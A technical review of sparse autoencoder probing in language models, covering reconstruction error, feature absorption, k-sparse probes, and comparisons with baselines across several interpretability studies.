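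If the SAE did lose something, the structure of its error can help explain what went wrong. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fitted a linear function that predicts the error vector $e$ from $x$, then tested it on new activations. Depending on the SAE, the function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in $e$. Shrinkage, which makes Gemma Scope reconstructions about 10% shorter than the original activations, accounts for only part of this. If the function had captured only shrinkage, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as $x$, but their cosine similarity with $x$ was only about 0.5.

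The researchers then looked at how the error changes as SAEs get wider. They studied layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer Smith and colleagues probed in the chat version, using SAEs with an L0 of about 60. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, while the linear part shrank towards a level above zero. They called the shrinking part absent features, since wider SAEs seem to learn them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits the total unexplained variance with

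$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the SAE's width, and puts the nonlinear part at 0.122. Applying these fits to two widths gives:

| Width | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1 million | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |

If the trend holds, absent features account for about 40% of the error in the narrower SAE but 15% in the wider one. Adding more latents would then leave most of the wider SAE's error in place. This split depends on extrapolating the curves, and the nonlinear part of the error was less stable at some other layers.

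One can apply the same split to the part of the error that affects a probe. An SAE with no latent for a concept omits the whole component every time, so the error along that direction is approximately a linear function of $x$. A latent with a threshold can instead produce a mostly nonlinear error. Suppose the concept's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly above 0.5 and drops it below. A linear fit to the concept's strength then explains only 20% of the variance in the error. A mostly linear error along the probe's direction would therefore suggest a missing or consistently shrunken feature, and a mostly nonlinear one would suggest a latent that sometimes fails to fire.

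But badly chosen latents don't seem to explain most nonlinear error. The researchers kept each SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents to activate. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the suggestion that the nonlinear part contains fewer features left to learn.

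Both parts of the error still affect the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to $\hat{x}$ inside Gemma, next-token loss improved roughly in proportion to the part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. A probe gap caused by nonlinear error could therefore still reflect lost information that the model uses, even if no single missing latent corresponds to it.

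### Are SAE errors more harmful than random errors?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He called the errors pathological. This was puzzling because training penalises only the length of the error, and these errors seemed to change predictions unusually strongly for their length.

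Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the comparison was too easy. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but Gurnee sampled random directions without favouring any of them. An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison moved each activation towards another one, but this also subtracted part of the original activation, which is especially disruptive. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction, trying both real activations and artificial ones with the same mean and covariance.

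The SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average when compared with these baselines. At layer 6, the artificial baseline and the SAE reconstructions changed predictions by nearly the same amount. The comparison varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to movement towards real activations than to movement in random directions.

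SAE errors probably lie largely in directions that matter to the model, as they would if the SAE were leaving out real features. But the artificial baseline did similar damage using only the mean and covariance of the activations, so we can't tell from this result which features are missing, or whether any particular concept is among them. The result also affects the choice of control in the refusal experiment, because almost any restored error would look important when compared with a uniformly random direction. The difference between activations from two unrelated prompts would be a fairer control.

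## Information kept but spread over many latents

An SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly without isolating any concept in a single latent. Suppose it has one latent per entry of the activation, each latent copies its entry, and the decoder copies each latent back to that entry. Then $\hat{x} = x$, and the reconstruction gap is zero for every concept. But the latents are no easier to interpret than the original entries, and SAEs are meant to produce latents that are. A ReLU SAE, whose latents can't be negative, can do the same with two latents per entry, one for positive values and one for negative.

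Karvonen and colleagues include a similar dictionary in SAEBench as a baseline. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, on 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. The reconstruction is perfect, and L0 roughly equals the number of entries in the activation.

A single latent may contain very little information about a concept. For example, if a concept raises each of 512 entries by 0.15, and each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a linear probe on all 512 entries has an AUROC of 0.99. A probe on 20 of them has an AUROC of 0.68, and a probe on one has 0.54, barely better than guessing. Probes on the latents that copy these entries have the same AUROCs.

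Measuring L0 would immediately reveal the copying dictionary. But SAEs with a low L0 can have a milder form of the same problem, so researchers also test how well a probe does with only a few latents.

### Splitting the shortfall into loss and spread

Let $S_k(z)$ be the test score of a k-sparse probe, which may use only $k$ selected latents. Its shortfall compared with a probe on $x$ splits into two parts:

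$$S(x) - S_k(z) = \underbrace{[S(x) - S(\hat{x})]}_{\text{loss}} + \underbrace{[S(\hat{x}) - S_k(z)]}_{\text{spread}}$$

Loss is the reconstruction gap. Spread is the further drop from using a few latents instead of the whole reconstruction. Two invented SAEs show why it helps to separate them:

| SAE | $S(x)$ | $S(\hat{x})$ | $S_1(z)$ | Loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
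| B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The best single latent does equally well in both SAEs, but for different reasons. SAE A has dropped much of what the probe on $x$ relied on, so it probably needs more latents or different training data. SAE B has kept nearly all of it but divided it among many latents. If a probe on 20 of B's latents scored 0.95, the spread at $k = 20$ would be only 0.02.

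Spread can be negative, because a probe on latents can detect concepts that a linear probe on $\hat{x}$ can't. In the earlier example with the concept "$x$ isn't zero", the probe on $\hat{x}$ had an AUROC of 0.5 and a probe on two latents had 1.0, so the spread at $k = 2$ is $-0.5$.

Even a single latent can score higher than the reconstruction if the decoder mixes it with another. Suppose latent 1 is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, latent 2 is 1 for a random half of the examples, and both have the same decoder direction. The reconstruction then contains only their sum. A positive and a negative example tie when latent 2 is 0 for the positive and 1 for the negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so AUROC on $\hat{x}$ is 0.875. Latent 1 alone has an AUROC of 1.0. If the probe on $x$ also scores 1.0, the loss is 0.125 and the spread is $-0.125$. Here the decoder lost information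 that the latents still contained.

With few training examples, spread can also be negative simply because a probe with a handful of weights overfits less than one with thousands.

### How k-sparse probing works

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed the method in 2023 to find individual neurons that respond to particular contexts. The version for SAEs has four steps:

1. Pool the latents over tokens, so that each text has one value per latent. Karvonen and colleagues tried the average and the maximum over all tokens except padding, and chose the average because it was slightly more accurate. To measure spread, the reconstruction needs the same treatment, which works for averages but not for maxima.

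2. Select $k$ latents using only the training data.

3. Fit a new logistic regression to those $k$ latents.

4. Score it on texts that played no part in the selection or the fitting.

There are two common ways to select the latents. The mean-difference rule computes

$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

for each latent and keeps the $k$ largest. It is fast because it requires only two averages per latent. L1 selection first fits a logistic regression to all the latents, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. A researcher can adjust its strength until about $k$ weights remain, or fix the strength and keep the $k$ largest weights. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, which is one reason to refit in step 3.

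The mean-difference rule doesn't account for how much a latent varies within each class. Suppose latent A is 2 higher on average in positive examples but has a standard deviation of 10, while latent B is 1 higher with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule ranks A higher, but if both are normally distributed, A has an AUROC of 0.56 and B has 0.92. The rule also scores each latent separately, so it may select two latents that fire on the same texts, although the second adds nothing. L1 selection evaluates the latents together and tends to avoid such duplicates. However, it is biased toward latents with large values, because they need only small weights and so incur a smaller penalty.

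A poor choice of latents raises the spread even if a better set of $k$ latents exists. This may not matter much in practice, since Smith and colleagues tried both rules on their harmful-intent data, refitting without regularisation after L1 selection, and got similar results.

### From one latent to a benchmark

Gao and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2024. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels for properties that a good SAE might be expected to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset they fitted a separate one-input logistic regression to every latent and recorded the lowest loss:

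$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(w h_i + b) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(w h_i + b)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y$ is the label and $h_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, its value before the encoder sets most latents to zero. If half the labels are positive, guessing gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105.

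Using pre-activations makes the test more lenient. In a TopK SAE, a latent might narrowly miss the top $k$ on half the positive texts and contribute nothing to their reconstruction. Its pre-activation would still be high on those texts, so the failure would barely affect this metric. Since a probe on a pre-activation is a linear probe on $x$, the metric measures whether any encoder direction matches the concept, not whether the latent fires on the right texts.

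Picking the best latent after trying them all requires fresh test data to measure how well it works. With 100,000 useless latents and 100 training examples, half of them positive, the best latent would have a training AUROC of about 0.75 by chance.

On GPT-2 Small, the metric generally improved with wider SAEs. It improved and then worsened as L0 increased, with poor results at an L0 of 512, where many latents fired very often. On GPT-4, it improved throughout the SAE's training, even though the SAE learned without labels. Gao and colleagues consider it a major limitation that the metric depends on assumptions about which features are natural.

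SAEBench's version has 35 tasks from five datasets. They cover the profession described in a biography, the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament texts, the programming language of GitHub code, and the topic of news articles. Each task is to decide whether a text belongs to one class, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples cut to 128 tokens. For the code, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters as a rough way to avoid licence notices. They select latents by mean difference and use $k$ = 1, 2 and 5, but focus on $k = 1$ because one latent per concept would be easiest for a person to work with.

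The SAEs with the best single latents on this benchmark did not have the best reconstructions. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU design came last on loss recovered, but ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest one-latent scores. The scores all fell within a narrow range, so this ranking shouldn't carry much weight.

A third version, sae-probes, is based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. They probed the last token, so each latent contributes its value at that token instead of its average over the text. This favours latents that represent a conclusion the model has reached by the end, whereas averaging favours latents that fire throughout a text, such as one for French.

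### Few latents on unfamiliar prompts

In the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues found that no single latent could fit even the training data. The reconstruction gap on that data was only 0.00087 for the original Gemma Scope SAE, so nearly all of the single latent's shortfall came from information being spread over multiple latents rather than lost in reconstruction.

With about 20 latents, the probe fitted the training data and did well on similar test prompts, but it did clearly worse on the OOD prompts. The post is slightly inconsistent about how many latents are needed, giving about 20 in its summary but reporting in its results section that most of the gap closes at five. In both accounts, a gap remained out of distribution. SAEs fine-tuned on chat data did better, especially those with a low L0, and their best single latent sometimes came close to the linear probe on $x$.

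The k-sparse probe generalised worse than the probe on $x$. The researchers had expected it to generalise better, because a probe limited to a few latents would have to use the most important features and ignore minor patterns specific to the training data. Part of the gap comes from information lost in the reconstruction. Out of distribution, the probe on the whole reconstruction scored 0.048 below the probe on $x$, or 0.039 below for the fine-tuned SAE, so a k-sparse probe that did as well as the reconstruction probe would have the same deficit.

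Using few latents may also make a probe fragile. Suppose the SAE has many latents that each separate the training data perfectly, but out of distribution each is wrong for 10% of examples, independently of the others. A probe that adds up $k$ of them gets these scores:

| Latents used | AUROC, training data | AUROC, OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.991 |
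| 5 | 1.0 | 0.999 |

A probe on one latent fails whenever that latent fails, while a probe on five usually still works because the other four outweigh the one that failed. Nothing in the training data favors the probe on five. Real cues aren't independent, and no latent in the study was perfect on the training data, so the numbers in the table shouldn't be compared with the study's. They do show how a sparse probe can fit its training data and still transfer worse than a dense one, even when every cue it uses is at least as reliable as the dense probe's.

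### Feature absorption

The best-understood cause of spread is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to fire on particular cases because more specific latents fire instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using the first letter of a word, a concept with unambiguous labels. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter, trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the word itself, and then looked for the latent that best matched each probe.

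In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction also includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of that of the main latent, 6510. This is small, but random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. On "short", latent 1085 is about five times as active as latent 6510 typically is on the words that activate it, so latent 1085 adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

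Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model uses this component. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the probe's direction from the latent. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore in latent 1085, and anyone relying on the apparent meaning of latent 6510 would have missed it.

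Sparsity explains why an SAE would learn this. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The word "short" has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and other S-words have $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents,

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\bigl((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x\bigr), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot x)$$

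with decoder directions $d_1 = f_1$ and $d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$. The amount of absorption, $\delta$, runs from 0 to 1. On "short", $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. On other S-words, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the reconstruction is also perfect. But the sum of the latents on "short" is $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases. If "short" makes up 5% of all inputs and other S-words 20%, the average sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

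The proof compares only SAEs of this form, so it doesn't show that training will find the absorbed solution. The researchers tested this by training a four-latent SAE on artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with a second, more general feature, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. If the general feature's strength varied, its latent still fired weakly when both features occurred. The researchers call this partial absorption.

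Absorption spreads information over several latents without losing any of it. If absorption is full and "short" again makes up a fifth of the S-words, a probe on $\hat{x}$ has an AUROC of 1.0 because the reconstruction is perfect. A probe on $z_1$ alone gives "short" the same score as words that don't start with S, so its AUROC is $0.8 + 0.2/2$, or 0.90. Adding $z_2$ brings it back to 1.0.

One extra latent is enough here only because one word absorbed the feature. If the missing fifth of S-words were 100 equally common words, each with its own latent, adding one of those latents to the probe would raise AUROC by 0.001, and a probe on 20 latents would score about 0.92.

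Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a concept divides into a few easily recognised parts. In a layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Adding a second latent markedly improved the k-sparse probe for that letter but hardly changed the score for "N". They count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, which a latent for a single word would rarely do.

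They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, widening SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered but increased absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

### The probe as a reference for measuring absorption

To count absorption, researchers use a linear probe on $x$ to determine when a latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues start with the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter being tested fire. For each word, they estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's spelling. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next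 largest by a fixed margin. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because these strict conditions miss cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The measurement also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token, so changing the latents on the word itself has little effect.

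Karvonen and colleagues replaced the causal test with a calculation that works at any layer. Let $p$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Each latent adds $z_i\,d_i \cdot p$ to the reconstruction along that direction. If the probe is correct but the main latents together add less than the $x \cdot p$ present in the activation, the score for that word is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\,d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\,d_i\cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\,d_i\cdot p}$$

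For example, if $x \cdot p$ is 5, the main latents add 3 and the absorbing ones add 1, the score is $1/4$. If the main latents are inactive and other latents supply the direction, as on "short", the score is 1. Words that don't meet the conditions score 0, and the final result is the average score over all words the probe gets right.

This version captures partial and shared absorption, but it may overcount. Under SAEBench's settings, any latent with a positive contribution can count as absorbing, however small its overlap with $p$. In a crowded activation space, unrelated latents will overlap slightly with $p$ by chance. The score also depends on the probe. If the probe for S learned a direction that partly represents the sound "sh", latents that correctly represent that sound would look as if they had absorbed the letter.

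### What a probe on all the latents misses

A probe that can use every latent is almost blind to spread, because it can add the pieces back together. That makes it useful for detecting spread when a researcher compares it with a k-sparse probe:

$$S(x) - S_k(z) = [S(x) - S_{\text{all}}(z)] + [S_{\text{all}}(z) - S_k(z)]$$

This split uses the latents throughout, so a decoder that mixes two latents can't distort it. The last term can still be negative if the probe on all the latents overfits.

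*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* applies this comparison to models trained repeatedly on their own output. The researchers trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on text from the previous generation, and trained control models on the same amount of real text. They then fine-tuned the original SAE on each new model.

In Pythia, fine-tuning mostly restored the SAE's reconstruction, but probes on its top one, two or five latents still performed worse than the control model's. Probes on all the latents performed about as well as the control's, so the SAE had kept the information but concentrated less of it in individual latents. Gemma didn't show this lasting effect, and the researchers trained each sequence of models only once, so the Pythia result may not be typical.

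The paper's rotation argument shows how information can be spread over several latents without changing the reconstruction. Suppose latent 1 contains a concept $c$, which is 0 or 1, and latent 2 contains unrelated noise $n$ with a standard deviation of 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives $(c+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(n-c)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe on both latents can still recover $c$ perfectly by subtracting the second from the first, but the best single latent now has an AUROC of only 0.76.

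Probing all the latents may not be enough to distinguish two SAEs, even when one reconstructs activations much better than the other. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* compares a ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M with a new version whose activation function is learned. Both have 16,384 latents, with about 160 active at a time. The new version had 35% less squared error and raised the model's next-token loss by 0.141, compared with 0.258 for the ReLU SAE. Yet probes on all the latents averaged 93.71% accuracy over eight tasks for the new version and 93.69% for the ReLU SAE. Both scored 99.96% at identifying a text's language.

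The researchers present this as a sanity check that better reconstruction hadn't lowered probe accuracy, and they don't claim that the new latents are easier to interpret. One would expect this result if the old SAE's extra error had little to do with these eight tasks. The result is also compatible with the new SAE having moved each concept from one latent to fifty, or from fifty to one. K-sparse probes on the same tasks could distinguish these cases.

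## Baselines that a probe score has to beat

A probe score means little without a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They checked the last token of each text and found that the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A rule based only on the last character might have done about as well.

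Current SAE probes easily beat single entries of the activation, but they usually lose to the best probes researchers could train on the whole activation. Baselines that use SAEs or models with random weights score closer to SAE probes than one might expect.

### Single entries of the activation

The simplest baseline is a k-sparse probe on the entries of $x$ instead of the latents. If an SAE's best latent predicts a concept no better than the best single entry, the SAE hasn't made the concept easier to find. But the best entry is easy to beat when nothing pushes the model's features to line up with single entries.

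The residual stream is the running vector $x$ that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. If we rotate $x$ with a matrix $Q$ and adjust every layer's weights to match, the rotations cancel, since $(WQ^{\top})(Qx) = Wx$. The entries of $x$ change, but the model's predictions stay the same, apart from some details of how models normalise the vector. We therefore have little reason to expect a concept's direction to lie along a single entry rather than any other direction. Inside a layer, however, a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately, so a rotation there would change the output. This makes single neurons a more demanding baseline than single entries of the residual stream.

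Suppose the activation has 2,304 entries, as in Gemma 2 2B, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. The concept shifts the activation by 5 along a random direction.

| Probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The concept's direction | 0.9998 |
| A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it | 0.76 |
| The best single entry | 0.61 |
| A typical entry | 0.53 |

The latent in the second row is badly misaligned with the concept but still easily beats every entry. Karvonen and colleagues use principal components as a baseline. These don't depend on the choice of axes, but they follow the variance of the activations, which may have little to do with the concept.

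### The best probe on the whole activation

A harder test is whether SAE probes help someone who could use any other method. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this test on 113 binary classification datasets, including difficult ones such as predicting whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data was poor, because a probe that starts from a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to learn the wrong pattern.

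The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on $x$: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each had ten possible settings. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents selected by the mean-difference rule.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added, and they call the approach a "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. The change in test AUROC measures what the SAE probes add to the baselines, and it can be negative. If the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, adding the SAE probe lowers the test AUROC by 0.02. Picking the method on test data would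 hide this drop, because adding a method could then never lower the score.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the training data worse in three ways:

- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
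- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any point in these ranges. They were still often competitive under scarcity and imbalance, where the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets. For flipped labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one fixed SAE probe.

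The researchers used average test scores to narrow down the SAEs, which slightly favours the SAE probes and makes the negative result more convincing. But they ran everything at layer 20, where the baselines did best, which makes the result less convincing because some concepts may be easier to read from a few latents at another layer.

SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression on test data that differed from the training data. The eight datasets for this test included translations, altered names and harder versions of the same task. In the "living room" task, the best latent's AUROC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 on the French test sentences. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

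They also checked whether the SAE probes relied on latents for irrelevant patterns. For three of the tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised OOD AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, including "living room", while the third seemed to need all eight latents. The gains were much smaller than the drop from in-distribution to OOD data, so the remaining latents must also have transferred badly.

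The "living room" latent may still match something in the model well. In English sentences, the phrase and its meaning always occur together, so we can't tell from the training data which of them the label refers to. The latent appears to represent the English phrase, but the French test requires detecting the meaning. The latent's low score shows that it is a poor detector for the translated task, but doesn't show that the SAE misrepresented a feature.

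### Combining information from all the tokens

An earlier study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in experiments at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues' probes could use the largest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. Their baseline probes could likewise use the largest value of each entry of $x$ across the prompt.

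Taking the maximum over tokens makes sense for a latent, since it shows whether the latent fired anywhere in the text, but it makes much less sense for an entry of $x$ and turns the best single entry from a strong baseline into a weak one. In the example with 2,304 entries, suppose the concept appears on only one of 100 tokens. For a latent along the concept's direction, the largest value is typically about 2.5 without the concept and 5 with it, so AUROC is about 0.99. The best single entry shifts by less than 0.4 on that one token, and its maximum is usually on another token, so its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

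Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling entries in this way works poorly and tried a better method, an attention-pooled probe:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot x_u}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ learns which tokens to weight heavily, and $v$ learns what to read from them. Neither depends on the choice of axes. They compared the methods on a random selection of 60 datasets:

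| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and attention-pooled on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from 2.2% to 19.6% came from giving the SAE probe more tokens than the baseline. When both could use the whole text, more than half of the SAE probe's wins disappeared.

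None of these percentages is possible with 60 datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison probably covered fewer datasets than planned. If so, the better baseline reduced the number of wins by only five. The direction of the change is plausible, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Results that favour SAE probes

Bricken and colleagues' best result for SAEs came from prompts translated into other languages or encodings, such as Korean, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). The probe on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, so it ranked about 4% of pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. The probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.90 and ranked about 10% wrongly. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

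This is the opposite of the "living room" result, where the latent stopped working when the language changed. The difference may arise because the two studies used different models, or because the Anthropic team trained its SAE on extra biology text. It may also arise because a probe that combines many latents could include some for several languages, while the "living room" test relied on a single latent for an English phrase. One dataset isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

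On prompts written by people, probes on raw activations did slightly better than probes on latents. The training prompts were synthetic, and in some of them, requests for academic formatting usually came with harmless questions. The team found this misleading pattern by looking at which latents the probe relied on. They describe all these results as preliminary and call raw activations a strong baseline.

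They also trained a probe on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the probes on latents or raw activations. They suggest that shrinkage leaves a small part of each feature in the error.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also found that SAE probes did better than their baseline on safety-related datasets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, these probes used every latent, combined several tokens and recorded only whether each latent had fired, while the baseline used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from recording only whether latents fired, so the extra tokens may explain much of the advantage, as they did in the pooling experiment.

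*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* likewise reports that SAE-based probes beat ordinary probes on raw activations. It recommends them when monitoring has to add little computation. When more computation is available, it recommends adding a description of the task to the model's prompt and probing the resulting activations. This method, which doesn't need an SAE, is another baseline that SAE probes have to beat.

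Latents can also help people find labelling errors in a dataset. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, although both had been fitted to the original labels.

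That comparison favors the latent because it covers only sentences whose original labels are wrong. Random guessing would be right on half of them, and a classifier can do well simply by fitting the original labels less closely. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate, so the latent did worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression on $x$ also exposed the labelling errors, and running it over ordinary text revealed the punctuation pattern in the AI-writing dataset. SAEs made such problems easier to notice, partly because public websites already provide descriptions of their latents.

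### Very few positive examples

A monitor for rare misbehaviour might be trained on thousands of ordinary examples but only a handful of bad ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests this case on spam emails and dishonest answers. It uses only 1 to 10 positive examples but, unlike the experiments with two to 1,024 examples in total, keeps plenty of negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The SAE probes used 1,024 latents, and the alternatives included linear and attention probes.

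For the five best kinds of probe, using all the negatives instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. There was almost no gain with 50 to 150 positives, and no clear gain on spam in text messages. The paper's results suggest that a small balanced sample can make a baseline look weaker than it needs to be when many more negatives are available. The paper doesn't claim that SAE probes did better than linear ones.

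With so few positives, it is also difficult to choose a method by its validation score. Setting aside three of five positive examples for validation would leave two for training, and three would still be too few to rank the methods reliably. The researchers therefore fixed the probes' settings in advance for their main results. Unreliable rankings may be one reason that adding SAE probes to the candidate methods didn't help at the smallest sample sizes, since the selection procedure could have chosen them for the wrong datasets.

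### SAEs with random weights

A trained SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and some may match a concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measures how much of an SAE's score might arise this way by training SAEs with some of their weights held at or near random values:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
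- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The researchers trained these on the same data as ordinary SAEs. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, 1 latent | Probe accuracy, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
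| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The probing tasks come from SAEBench, and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

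The paper's summary says that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The two baseline scores come from different baselines. Of the three, the frozen decoder does best on one-latent probing but badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does best on editing but badly on one-latent probing. The probing difference is also fairly consistent. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs beat the frozen ones significantly in 21 of 30 one-latent comparisons, even though each had only three training runs. With five latents, the best frozen SAE in the table makes about a third more errors than the trained one (20.3% against 15.1%).

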